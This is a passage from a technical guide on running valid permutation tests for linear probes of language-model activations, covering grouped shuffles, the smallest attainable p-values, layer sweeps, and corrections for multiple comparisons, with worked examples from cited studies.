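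Software doesn't prevent this mistake. The scikit-learn function permutation_test_score refits whatever classifier the researcher gives it. It repeats the penalty search if the classifier includes one, but if the researcher has already set the penalty using the real labels, it keeps that penalty.

Papers also often average a handful of shuffles and report the mean beside the real score. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) averaged ten, for example. The average estimates the centre of the null distribution but doesn't show its width. With five shuffles, *p* can't be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17, however good the probe is.

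The EEG study shows why the spread of the shuffled scores matters. Its probe for telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia had an AUC of 0.670, while the shuffles averaged 0.517. The shuffled scores had a standard deviation of 0.106, so the gap was only about 1.4 standard deviations. The *p* value was 0.099, which means nine of the 100 shuffles did at least as well as the real labels. In the study's other task, where the standard deviation was 0.010, the same gap would have been about 15 standard deviations.

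Averaging shuffled-label scores over layers can also make a real result look stronger than it is. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports probes that predict whether a model's answer to a medical question is correct. With shuffled labels, the AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers but reached 0.622 at one layer. With real labels, it ranged from 0.710 to 0.770. The lowest real score is therefore about 0.22 above the shuffled average, but only about 0.09 above the highest shuffled score.

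### Ojala and Garriga's two tests

The procedure so far is the first of two tests in Ojala and Garriga (2010), *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*. It tests whether the data and the classes have any real connection. The second tests whether the classifier benefits from relations between the measurements (for a probe, the entries of the activation).

For the second test, the researcher keeps the labels and shuffles each entry of the activations separately among messages of the same class. The user messages keep the same set of values for entry 1 and for entry 2, but values that occurred together in one message no longer do. The researcher then reruns the analysis and computes *p* as before. A small *p* means the classifier does better on the real data than on data where only the differences in single entries remain.

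Suppose an activation has two entries that contain the same content term, which varies between messages with a standard deviation of 3. The first entry is also 1 higher for user messages and 1 lower for tool messages. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the content and identifies the role every time. After the within-class shuffle, the content terms no longer match, so the second entry doesn't help and the best accuracy falls to 63%. The second test gives a small *p* because the probe relied on the relation between the entries.

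For transformer activations, this result depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If the researcher first rotated the activations so that one entry held the difference between the original two, that entry alone would identify the role. The shuffle would then leave the accuracy at 100%, and *p* would be 1. A linear probe does equally well on the rotated activations because they contain the same information. A large *p* in the second test is therefore no evidence that a label can't be decoded, and probe studies need the first test.

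### What a small *p*-value establishes

A small *p* in the first test is evidence that the labels and activations are dependent, but the dependence may be tiny. With 5,000 independent messages from four equally common roles, an accuracy of 27% is more than three standard deviations above 25%, yet the probe is barely better than guessing. A paper should therefore report the score, the mean and spread of the null distribution, and *p*.

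In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested 25 language models with a linear probe that classifies a sentence by the direction between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each set-up, they fitted 100 probes on different random samples of 1,600 sentences, and built null probes the same way with shuffled labels. They counted a set-up as successful only if its mean accuracy was significantly higher than the null mean and at least 5% above it.

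The significance test was Welch's *t*-test, which compares two averages. A permutation *p*-value instead depends on how often a single shuffled analysis matches the real one. Averages over 100 runs are very precise, so the *t*-test can detect trivial differences. For example, if accuracy varied by 2 points between runs, a gap of 0.6 points would be significant before correction for multiple tests.

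Li and Kim chose the 5% margin by probing the token just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where the model's activations can't yet reflect the error. Those results ranged from −2.62% to 1.65%. By the full criterion, probes trained on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook succeeded on 9 of 67 test data sets in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 63 in Qwen3-14B. The probes had two classes, but a margin based on a case with no signal would work equally well for roles or personas.

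A small *p* also doesn't rule out confounds. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything in the activations, including the meaning, length and topic of the text. A probe that relied on the length of the question would also have dropped to chance when the researchers in the medical study shuffled the labels, so their shuffles don't establish the study's conclusion that the probe reads "the correctness signal, not spurious structure in the hidden states".

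The same problem affects a ten-class probe in Cacioli (2026), *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*. Cacioli trained small transformers on an invented language in which each noun goes with one of ten shape words. In "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", for example, "mundi" is the shape word, and every blicket has the same one. The probe predicted the shape word from the activation at the point where the model has to produce it. On 80 items with three-fold cross-validation, it reached 99.2% accuracy at layer 6. The average over 100 shuffles was 11.5%, slightly above the 10% expected from uniform guessing, and *p* was below 0.01. No shuffle can have matched the real score, since a single match would have raised *p* to 2/101, or about 0.02.

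The test doesn't establish that the models encode the link between noun and shape rather than just the noun, though Cacioli takes it as confirmation that they do. The language had only 32 trained nouns, so nouns must have recurred among the 80 items. With random folds, a probe that recognised a noun could have learned its shape from the training items. Shuffling the labels item by item would give the same noun different shapes, so recognising it would no longer help. The low null of 11.5% suggests that the labels were shuffled this way, because such a probe could have scored far higher if all of a noun's items had received the same new shape. The probe's accuracy was already 83–87% at the first layer, which also fits noun recognition. A control task that assigns each noun a random shape would show how much of the score noun recognition can explain.

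The near-perfect probe score also did not mean that the models could apply shapes to new nouns. When Cacioli put one example sentence about a new noun in the prompt, the average rank of that noun's correct shape word improved from 5.65 to 4.28. The rank improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun, so the models had learned hardly anything specific to the noun in the example.

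A small *p* doesn't show that the model computed the label. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. A permutation test that gave a small *p* there would be correct, so measuring what training contributed requires a random-weights baseline.

### Which classes the probe can tell apart

Shuffling all the labels tests the hypothesis that no class differs from any other, so one distinctive class is enough to reject it. For example, the five-role probe that recognised only system messages was 40% accurate, which would give the smallest possible *p*.

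A researcher can build a separate null for each class by saving the probe's predictions from every shuffle. This takes almost no extra computation, but a class can reach significance even if the probe separates it from only one other class. In the same example, the AUC of 0.625 for user messages would be significantly above 0.5 with 500 messages, but only because the probe could tell them from system messages.

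A pairwise test checks whether two roles, such as user and tool, differ. The researcher discards messages from all other roles, trains a two-class probe and shuffles the labels between those two roles only. Each pair needs its own shuffles and tuning. A pairwise test can also detect a class that lies between two others, which a yes/no probe for that class against all the rest may miss.

*The Granularity Axis* (2026) places 75 social roles on five levels from micro to macro, with 15 roles per level, and looks for a direction in the activations that follows this order. The paper runs several tests with 20,000 shuffles. Evidence for the overall order was strong when the researchers kept the direction they had found with the real labels, but weaker when they rebuilt it after each shuffle. The two highest levels were not significantly different, so the paper doesn't claim to have established the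 whole order.

Running many pairwise tests requires a stricter threshold and more shuffles. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Four roles make six pairs, so the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0083, and each pair needs at least 119 shuffles to reach it. Thirty personas make 435 pairs, and each needs at least 8,699 shuffles. With only 100 shuffles per pair and the uncorrected formula for *p*, about four of the 435 pairs would get a *p* of zero even if the activations contained no information about the persona.

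## Shuffling labels when examples are not independent

A permutation test assumes that labels are exchangeable, which is rarely true of single tokens in identity and role data. Thousands of tokens come from one conversation, and many conversations share one persona. If all 500 tokens of a conversation have the label "pirate", a shuffle that scatters 30 persona labels across them produces a labelling that could never have occurred. The rule is to shuffle labels at the level at which the researcher assigned them and keep the rest of the data's structure intact.

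### Why a token shuffle gives false positives

In the earlier example of 5,000 tokens from ten conversations, the 95% margin around the chance level was about 8 percentage points. Shuffling labels token by token ignores how the tokens are grouped into conversations and produces a null distribution with a margin of only about 1 point, so a test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 41% of the time.

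Alve simulated the same problem with recordings of people. Each person had 8 to 30 recordings, which were far more similar to each other than to anyone else's. Each person was also given one of two labels, which were unrelated to the recordings. One analysis used a Mann–Whitney test, which amounts to shuffling the labels among individual recordings while keeping the classifier's scores fixed. The other shuffled the labels among people and reran every step.

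| People | False positives, recordings treated as independent | False positives, labels shuffled among people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 40 | 76.7% | 3.3% |
| 80 | 80.0% | 2.5% |

Each rate comes from 40 to 60 simulated data sets, so even the 10% rate is compatible with the intended 5%. Adding people didn't improve the analysis that counted recordings. The average AUC per person stayed between 0.48 and 0.53, close to the chance level of 0.5, so it didn't reveal the problem.

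Shuffling labels across individual tokens can also hide a leak between training and test data. If random folds split a conversation, a probe can predict the persona from features specific to that conversation. A token shuffle gives tokens from the same conversation different labels, so these features stop being useful and the null accuracy drops to chance, as probably happened with Cacioli's nouns. If labels are instead shuffled across whole conversations, the features still predict the label, and the leak raises the null accuracy too.

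Dependence does the most harm when it affects both the labels and the measurements. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) simulated families whose members had similar measurements in *Multi-level block permutation*. Free shuffling kept false positives at the intended rate when the explanatory variable was unrelated to family, but not when relatives also resembled each other on that variable. Persona labels are an extreme case because every token in a conversation has the same label.

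Winkler and colleagues then looked for links between body size and the local thickness or area of the cortex in about 500 people, many of them siblings. When they shuffled freely, four small brain regions showed significant links, even after correction for searching the whole brain. None remained significant when they shuffled only in ways that preserved the family structure.

The null distribution can be wide when the researcher shuffles labels at the right level. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* tests a dementia probe on a data set of 11,267 four-second segments from only 59 people. Its author, Zare, averaged each person's activations and shuffled the diagnoses among people. The null distribution had a standard deviation of 0.106, so an AUC of 0.670 was not significant (*p* = 0.099).

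If the 11,267 segments had been independent, the null distribution would have had a standard deviation of about 0.006, and a score of 0.670 would have been about 30 standard deviations above 0.5. With 59 people, small differences in score can change whether a result is significant. A second pretrained network scored 0.687 against a null of 0.498 ± 0.090 (*p* = 0.02).

### Whole groups, within groups and within strata

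*Permutation inference for the general linear model*, an earlier paper from Winkler's group, distinguishes two kinds of restricted shuffle. Whole-block shuffles move all the examples in a group together, while within-block shuffles swap labels only inside each group.

Whole-group shuffles suit labels that are constant within a group. If the label is the persona and each conversation has one persona, the researcher shuffles the labels among conversations, and all tokens in a conversation get the same new label. If the label is a trait of the persona, such as its emotion, the researcher has to shuffle the labels among personas instead. All conversations with "the pirate" then get the same new emotion, and 30 personas give 30 units to shuffle, however many conversations each persona has.

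Shuffling labels within groups suits designs in which every group contains every class. Ye and colleagues made five copies of each of their 250 passages, each in the tags for a different role, so a valid shuffle would exchange the five role labels among the copies of a passage. All 1,024 tokens in a copy would still share one label, so this design needs both within-group and whole-block shuffling. Winkler and colleagues handle such nested designs by drawing the data as a tree and marking which branches can be swapped. Branches can be swapped only if they have the same size and internal structure. The researcher has to know which examples are related, but doesn't need to estimate how strongly.

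Shuffling labels within groups can still make the null distribution too narrow. In Zare's test with a null standard deviation of only 0.010, every patient contributed segments from during and between seizures, and the shuffle exchanged these labels within each patient. But a seizure usually covers several consecutive segments, and neighbouring segments probably resemble each other, so the true spread may be wider. The result would hold even if the standard deviation were five times as large.

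Shuffling labels within strata holds another variable constant, such as topic or token position. In the 30-persona study, shuffling persona labels among the 120 conversations on each topic would keep the topics balanced across personas. A free shuffle would give some personas more conversations about money than others, adding variation that the real design doesn't have. If the label and the stratum are related, shuffling within strata preserves that relation, so the null distribution includes the performance a probe can achieve from the stratum alone.

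These restrictions can reduce the test's power. Winkler and colleagues found a small but consistent loss of power when they restricted the shuffles on data that were independent. The loss was larger in small samples with complicated structures.

The shuffled labels must also stay consistent across cross-validation folds. A demonstration accompanying Etzel and Braver's *MVPA permutation schemes* compared four ways of shuffling labels on simulated brain scans. On one data set, with 64% accuracy, the four *p*-values ranged from 0.001 to 0.013. On another they ranged from 0.028 to 0.061, so the choice of method determined whether the result was significant at the 5% level. Both times, the highest *p* came from relabelling the data once and using those labels for training and testing in every fold.

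### Renaming the labels in each scenario

Ordinary chat logs need a different shuffle. User and assistant messages alternate, so shuffling role labels freely within a conversation creates sequences that no real chat has. One solution is to choose separately for each conversation whether to keep its labels or swap "user" and "assistant" on every message. This preserves the alternation, but the labels no longer mean the same thing from one conversation to the next.

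Kong and Li used this kind of shuffle for their probe of causal evidence. Their training set had 144 prompts, eight from each of 18 scenarios, and four possible labels. In each of 1,000 shuffles, they randomly renamed the four labels separately for each scenario and used the same renaming for all eight prompts in that scenario, so prompts that had shared a label still did.

Four labels can be renamed in 24 ways, so 18 scenarios allow 24¹⁸, or about 7 × 10²⁴, combinations. The number of scenarios therefore placed no practical limit on how small *p* could be. It was 1/1,001 for both of the study's measures in all three language models.

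The version in which Kong and Li tuned the penalty inside every shuffle was more demanding. The scenarios came from nine families of causal argument, and Kong and Li tested each Qwen2.5-7B probe on a family missing from its training data. The probe classified 20 of the 49 test pairs entirely correctly, with a balanced accuracy of 0.666, and *p* was again 1/1,001.

The two scenarios in a family may resemble each other because they concern the same kind of argument. A stricter shuffle would apply the same renaming to both. With nine families, this would still allow 24⁹, or about 2.6 trillion, combinations.

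### Six characters in three roles

Suppose a researcher studies a negotiation game with six characters, of whom two are buyers, two are sellers and two are mediators. Each character always has the same role. The researcher wants to know whether the role is decodable, beyond the identities of these particular characters, so the labels have to move among characters. Six characters can fill these roles in

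6! / (2! × 2! × 2!) = 90

ways. This is a simple case of the counting rule in Winkler and colleagues, who multiply such counts over all the branching points of a nested design.

Many of these assignments are equivalent for a probe. If every buyer becomes a seller and every seller a buyer, the same characters still share a role, and a retrained probe gets the same score because only the class names have changed. Three role names can be arranged in 3! = 6 ways, so the 90 assignments contain only 90/6 = 15 distinct ways to divide the characters into pairs. The real assignment always ties with five others, so even if it beats all the rest, *p* can't be lower than 6/90 = 1/15, or about 0.067.

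More tokens can't lower this limit. Ten million tokens per character would make each score more precise, but there would still be 15 partitions. Running 999 random shuffles doesn't help, because about 67 of them would reproduce the real partition. If the folds are random, the tied assignments may get slightly different scores, and *p* can then fall below 1/15 by chance. Testing more language models on the same six characters doesn't add partitions, since all the models share the role assignments.

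The role names aren't interchangeable if the probe was trained on other texts and isn't refitted. A fixed probe for "buyer" would score differently if buyers and sellers swapped labels, so all 90 assignments count separately and the smallest possible *p* is 1/90.

The table shows how quickly the limit falls when a retrained probe has more characters to work with.

| Characters | Roles | Assignments | Distinct partitions | Smallest *p* |
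|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, one character each | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3, two characters each | 90 | 15 | 0.067 |
| 8 | 4, two characters each | 2,520 | 105 | 0.0095 |
| 9 | 3, three characters each | 1,680 | 280 | 0.0036 |
| 12 | 3, four characters each | 34,650 | 5,775 | 0.00017 |

With one character per role, shuffling the characters cannot separate role from identity, and *p* is always 1. Adding three characters to the negotiation example lowers the smallest possible *p* from 0.067 to 0.0036. More characters also make a real effect easier to detect. In Alve's simulations, the person-level test detected a fairly strong effect in 25% of data sets with 20 people, 52% with 40 and 93% with 80.

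A researcher who has only six characters can have each play every role in separate conversations. The labels then vary within characters, as they do within passages in the design by Ye and colleagues. If each character plays each role once, there are 6⁶ = 46,656 ways to shuffle the labels within characters. Dividing by the six arrangements of the role names leaves 7,776, so the smallest possible *p* is about 0.00013.

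Brain imaging has the same limit. *Searchlight-based multi-voxel pattern analysis of fMRI by cross-validated MANOVA* (2014) recommends shuffling at the level of scanning runs, because separate runs can be treated as independent. For a comparison of two conditions, this means reversing the sign of the effect in some runs. Five runs have 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns, but reversing every sign doesn't change the statistic, so only 16 patterns are distinct and the smallest possible *p* is 1/16 = 0.0625. The paper notes that a typical experiment has too few runs to test a single person at the usual thresholds, so it combines shuffles from several people. The equivalent for probes would be to combine shuffles from several separate casts of characters.

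### Seventy-five social roles and four nulls

*The Granularity Axis* has enough roles to avoid this limit, but its results depend on what each shuffle changed. The researchers asked language models to play 75 social roles, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank. They averaged the activations from 1,200 answers per role, reducing 90,000 answers to 75 points. They computed the direction from the average of the 30 roles in the two lowest levels to the average of the 30 in the two highest. The roles' positions along this direction had a rank correlation with their levels of 0.947 in Qwen3-8B and 0.946 in Llama-3.1-8B.

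The researchers compared these results with four null distributions of 20,000 shuffles each. The table gives the *p*-values for the rank correlation and for the gap between the two highest levels.

| Null | Order, Qwen | Order, Llama | Top gap, Qwen | Top gap, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all 75 labels and rebuild the direction | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.320 | 0.318 |
| Shuffle only the 60 roles that define the direction, and rebuild it | 0.154 | 0.090 | 0.307 | 0.311 |
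| Contrast 30 random roles with 30 others | 0.132 | 0.072 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| Shuffle all 75 labels and keep the real direction | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.418 | 0.415 |

The paper attributes the disagreement about the overall order to the choice of roles that define the direction. The rebuilt nulls take this choice into account, unlike the fixed null.

The higher *p*-values probably don't mean that the order is due to chance. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures for Qwen, comparing each rebuilt direction with its own shuffled levels would give a typical correlation of only about 0.2. A correlation of 0.947 would then almost never occur, so a *p* of 0.131 suggests that the researchers compared the rebuilt directions with the real levels instead.

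Random directions can do well on that comparison because about 53% of the variation among the roles in Qwen lies along a single dimension that closely follows the levels. A contrast between two random sets of roles will often fall near that dimension. On this reading, the rebuilt nulls show that a direction that orders the roles can be found without the level labels.

The fixed null has the opposite weakness because the direction was built using the real labels, which gives them an advantage over the shuffled ones. A matched test would shuffle the levels, rebuild the direction from the shuffled levels and measure its correlation with them.

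### Reasoning states at the same position

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* shuffles labels within strata to account for token position. Mehrafarin and Konstas had two models reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks and stored the activation at every token. They then copied each activation into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Linear probes predicted these labels with an average AUC of 0.836 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.796 in Qwen2.5-7B.

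Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could reach an AUC above 0.5 from position alone. To measure this effect, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among activations at the same position in different questions. This preserved the success rate at each position but removed any other link between activations and labels. Probes trained on the shuffled labels had an average AUC of 0.552 in Llama and 0.532 in Qwen, so position explains only a small part of the real scores.

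The paper reports the differences, 0.284 and 0.263, as selectivity and doesn't compute a *p*-value from them. It notes that selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model. In the weakest case, a causal judgement task in Qwen, the real AUC was 0.524 and the shuffled AUC was 0.482, so the positive difference is no evidence that the label is decodable.

Repeating this shuffle 1,000 times wouldn't give a valid *p*-value. Activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, and neighbouring tokens probably often share a label. Because the shuffle treats each position separately, it breaks up runs of identical labels and would make the null distribution too narrow, just as shuffling single tokens does. It would be better to swap whole label sequences between questions with equally long chains, preserving both the runs and the success rate at each position.

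Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled whole groups when they tested whether probes transfer better between similar tasks. They trained a probe on each task and scored it on the 24 others, which gave 600 scores per model. In Llama, the average AUC was 0.71 between tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. In Qwen, the averages were 0.67 and 0.62. Scores that involve the same task are not independent, so they shuffled the reasoning types among the 25 tasks and recomputed the difference. In both models, none of 100,000 shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one.

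## Reading scores across layers

The tests so far apply to a probe at one layer. Most studies train a probe at every layer, or at a spread of layers, and plot the scores against depth. This layer sweep needs only one run of the language model, because a single pass produces the activations at every layer. But it also gives the researcher 30 or more chances to find a high score by luck, and the resulting curve is easy to overinterpret.

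Scores are comparable across layers only if every layer uses the same texts, labels, token positions and folds. The rule for choosing the penalty should also be the same, though the penalty it picks may differ. Activation norms tend to grow with depth, so without rescaling, a fixed *C* would amount to a weaker penalty at later layers and distort the curve of scores across layers.

The sweep should start at layer 0, the output of the embedding. Some papers use "layer 0" for the output of the first transformer layer instead. *Deneb-Vritra* probably does this, because its name probe reached 90% accuracy at "layer 0" while reading a marker token whose embedding is the same for every name.

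If the probe reads a token that is identical in every example, such as the last token of a fixed template, the embedding is identical too, so the layer-0 score has to be at chance even when the prompt spells out the label. If the researcher instead averages activations over all tokens, layer 0 is an average of word embeddings, and its score indicates how much the choice of words reveals about the label.

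### Flat curves, rises and late falls

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, got two very different curves with the same method. One came from two-class probes trained on Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, to tell positive from negative sentences. On test sentences whose adjectives never occurred in training, accuracy was 100% at layer 0 and at or near 100% in every later layer. Adjectives with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the probe could classify the new sentences without any information added by the layers.

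Leung then combined the adjectives with negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Neither the adjective nor the negation alone predicts this label. Accuracy was 50% at layer 0, then 59%, 64%, 56%, 73%, 88%, 97% and 98% over the next seven layers, and 100% at layer 8. With 64 test sentences, the standard error is about 6 points when accuracy is near 50%, so the dip at layer 3 is probably noise. The rise from 50% to 100% is far too large to be noise.

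A rise like this is good evidence that the model's layers made the label easier to read. Leung points out that it doesn't show that the model computes negation at layer 8. For persona and role labels, a rise may also just mean attention has copied a word from the prompt to the token the probe reads. Plotting the curve for a random-weights copy of the model alongside helps check for this.

Probe accuracy that is high at every layer can be hard to interpret, even with many classes. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, probed 14 models for five categories of system prompt, including persona, safety and format instructions. They combined 19 prompts with 100 queries and subtracted the activation for the same query without the prompt. Accuracy averaged 97.8% and was above 85% at every layer, against a chance level of 21%. They conclude that the models encode the prompt's category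 at every layer, even for safety prompts, which barely changed the geometry of the activations.

A simpler possible explanation is that the probe recognised individual prompts, of which there were only 19, and memorised their categories. It could do this unless each prompt's examples were all kept in the same fold.

Probe scores often fall in the later layers. *Layer by Layer* found that middle layers often do better than the last layer on a wide range of tasks. The later layers may have removed the label, made it small compared with other variation, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't decode. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), the identity of the input token became harder to decode with depth, though the paper suggests that the model may stay sensitive to the wording.

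### Why a peak doesn't locate the computation

A label can stay in the residual stream long after a layer adds it, even as the rest of the activation changes. Suppose layer 3 adds +1 to the activation of a user token and −1 to that of a tool token, along one direction, and no later layer alters this offset. Other content also varies along that direction, and this variation can't be predicted from the rest of the activation. If the variation is normally distributed and the two roles are equally common, its standard deviation determines the best accuracy a probe can reach.

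| Layer | Role offset | Standard deviation of other content | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±1 | 2 | 69% |
| 14 | ±1 | 1 | 84% |
| 30 | ±1 | 4 | 60% |

The score peaks at layer 14 because earlier layers removed some of the other content. The model computed the role at layer 3, and the whole offset is still present at layer 30. Finding out which layers compute or use a label takes experiments that change the activations at different depths.

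The layer where scores peak also depends on how the researcher extracts the activations. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 psychological features of words and compared three ways of extracting a word's vector. The extraction method strongly affected where a feature seemed to be located.

The best-known attempt to order labels by depth tried to get around some of these problems. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, studied eight kinds of linguistic label in the 24-layer version of BERT. They argued that a probe at one layer can't show where an example first becomes classifiable, because the information may be spread over several layers and later layers may discard it. Their probes were therefore cumulative. The probe for layer ℓ received a learned weighted average of layers 0 to ℓ, and the gain Δ(ℓ)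 was its score minus the score of the probe for layer ℓ − 1. They summarised the gains as an expected layer,

Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

where both sums start at layer 1. If the cumulative scores at layers 0 to 3 are 60, 70, 75 and 80, the gains are 10, 5 and 5, and the expected layer is (10 + 10 + 15)/20 = 1.75.

Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrase types, grammatical relations, semantic roles and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Tenney and colleagues found the same order when they looked at which layers got the most weight in a probe that could use all of them. For many labels, though, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow cues are enough for most examples and only the hard ones need later layers.

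The order also holds only on average. In a sentence about a player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a place. They changed the label to organisation only after identifying Toronto as the thing being smoked.

### Correcting for the best of 32 layers

Suppose the activations contain no information about the label and a researcher tests 32 layers at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

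1 − 0.95³² = 81%

Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so their scores are correlated. The true figure is therefore lower than 81%. It would be 5% if all the layers were identical, but otherwise it depends on the model and the data, and no simple formula gives it.

The maximum-statistic procedure estimates the effect of the search by including it in the permutation test:

1. Fix the layers, folds, score and tuning rule in advance.
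2. Run the analysis at every layer with the real labels and keep the highest score, *M*.
3. Shuffle the labels once, keeping groups intact, and use this one shuffled labelling at every layer.
4. Rerun the whole analysis at every layer and keep only the highest score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are *B* shuffled maximums.
6. Compute *p* with the same formula as before, counting the shuffled maximums that are at least as high as *M*.

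For example, suppose a probe for five equally common roles has its highest accuracy, 27.5%, at layer 17. In five of 999 shuffles, the probe reaches 27.5% at layer 17, so an ordinary test of that layer alone gives *p* = 0.006. But in 71 of the shuffles, it reaches 27.5% at one or more layers. The corrected *p* is 72/1,000, or 0.072, and the result is no longer significant.

Using the same shuffled labels at every layer preserves the correlation between layers. If each layer had its own shuffle, the shuffled scores would be independent and their maximum would usually be too high. In the example, *p* would be about 0.17 instead of 0.072. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* describes how brain researchers follow the same rule by keeping each image whole when they shuffle. It also explains why the correction works. A search produces a false positive only if its highest score passes the threshold,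 so the threshold should come from the distribution of highest scores.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies the procedure to a two-class probe for true and false statements. To build the null distribution, it swaps the labels at random within each pair of statements and reruns the search over 29 layers. None of the 200 shuffled maximums reached the real one, so *p* was 1/201, or about 0.005.

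The researcher can compare every layer's score with the same distribution of maximums. A layer is significant after correction if its score is above the 95th percentile of that distribution, but this doesn't show that the best layer is better than its neighbours. If the shuffled scores vary much more at some layers than at others, most of the maximums will come from those layers, and a signal at other layers will be harder to detect. To reduce this problem, the researcher can subtract each layer's shuffled mean from its real and shuffled scores, then divide by its shuffled standard deviation, before taking the maximum.

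A full search over 32 layers with 999 shuffles means 32,000 analyses, so the ridge-regression shortcut is especially useful here.

### Holm's method and the false discovery rate

Holm's method starts from an ordinary *p*-value for each layer. With 32 layers, it multiplies the smallest by 32, the next by 31 and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. Like the maximum statistic, it limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. It is valid however the layers are correlated, but it doesn't use the correlation. In the role example, it raises the *p* of 0.006 at layer 17 to 0.19, while the maximum statistic gives 0.072.

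Like Bonferroni's correction, Holm's method needs at least 639 shuffles for 32 layers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses Holm's method with 500 random baselines per test, which is enough for that paper's eight tests but would be too few for 32.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the layers declared significant. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest *p*-value is at most 0.05*k*/32, then declares the layers with the *k* smallest *p*-values significant. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) used false-discovery-rate correction to find the layers at which word position matters differently for content words and function words. The paper highlighted the layers where all four of its models had a significant difference in the same direction.

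This correction suits a map of the layers at which a label is decodable, where one wrong layer out of 20 does little harm. It is a poor basis for a claim about one particular layer, because when 19 layers contain a strong signal, the method can easily add a twentieth that contains none. The maximum statistic or Holm's method is better for such claims.

### Choosing the layer without the test data

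The simplest way to avoid a correction is to choose one layer in advance, perhaps from an earlier study of the same model, though the label may be easier to decode at another layer. A researcher with enough data can instead choose the layer on validation data and score it once on separate test data. This also avoids the inflation in the best layer's score, which remains when the maximum statistic is used to correct the *p*-value.

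The inflation can be large. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched 1,024 attention heads (the parallel parts of each layer's attention) in Mistral-7B for ones where the distances between demographic groups match the differences between those groups' survey answers. The study compared these distances directly and did not train a classifier. For groups defined by race and religion, the best head had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the survey, which was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0155 on the maximum-statistic test). But when Robbani chose the head on some of the data and scored it on the rest, the correlation was only 0.21 to 0.32.

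*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the effect of using test data to choose which layer to report in networks that process brain recordings. It covered 36 combinations of model, data set and trained or random weights. Choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine combinations, a middle layer beat the output only when it was chosen on test data. In 11 combinations, a middle layer still beat the output when it was chosen on validation data. The largest of these advantages, 0.202, also appeared with random weights, so it came from the architecture, not training.

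Searching over layers can also add very little bias. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) used nested cross-validation to estimate the bias from choosing layers and found it was 0.010 or less. The bias should be small when the scores are precise and change smoothly across layers, but a researcher can't assume either before running the check.

Validation data are useful only if they resemble the data the probe will be used on. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used validation data to select layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B, an 80-layer model, for two lie detectors. At those layers, both detectors were weak or close to chance on most of the other evaluations. The paper therefore used layers 22 and 36, which had been chosen with role-play data, for its main results. A persona probe tuned on one topic could fail in the same way on another.

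### How precisely the peak is known

Papers often report a single peak layer, though several layers may be practically tied. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) scores its probes by partial correlation, and the scores of the best three candidate layers in each model differed by less than 0.015. In Mistral 7B, they differed by 0.0006. With a difference that small, a slightly different sample could easily change which layer is the peak.

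A bootstrap estimates how much the best layer would vary with a different sample of conversations. The researcher draws conversations at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, repeats the whole sweep and records the best layer. After 1,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the recorded layers gives an approximate 95% interval for the best layer. Some conversations will appear more than once in a resample, and all copies of a conversation have to go in the same fold, or the probe will be tested on conversations it was trained on.

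*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) reports bootstrap intervals for the peaks of its probes, with a separate curve for each of five parts of a citation, such as the authors and the DOI (a document's permanent identifier). It also tests whether the scores rise with depth. For the DOI, the rank correlation between layer and AUC was 0.763, with *p* = 3.87 × 10⁻⁷. The standard formula gives this *p*-value for 32 independent points, but neighbouring layers aren't independent. A curve that drifts upwards by chance could produce a similar correlation, so the evidence for a trend is weaker than the *p*-value suggests.

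Repeatedly splitting the data in half is an alternative to the bootstrap. Robbani split the groups in half 200 times and each time chose the best attention head on one half. For groups defined by religion and political party, one head was best in 87 of the splits. It was a strong candidate, but other heads were best in the remaining 113.

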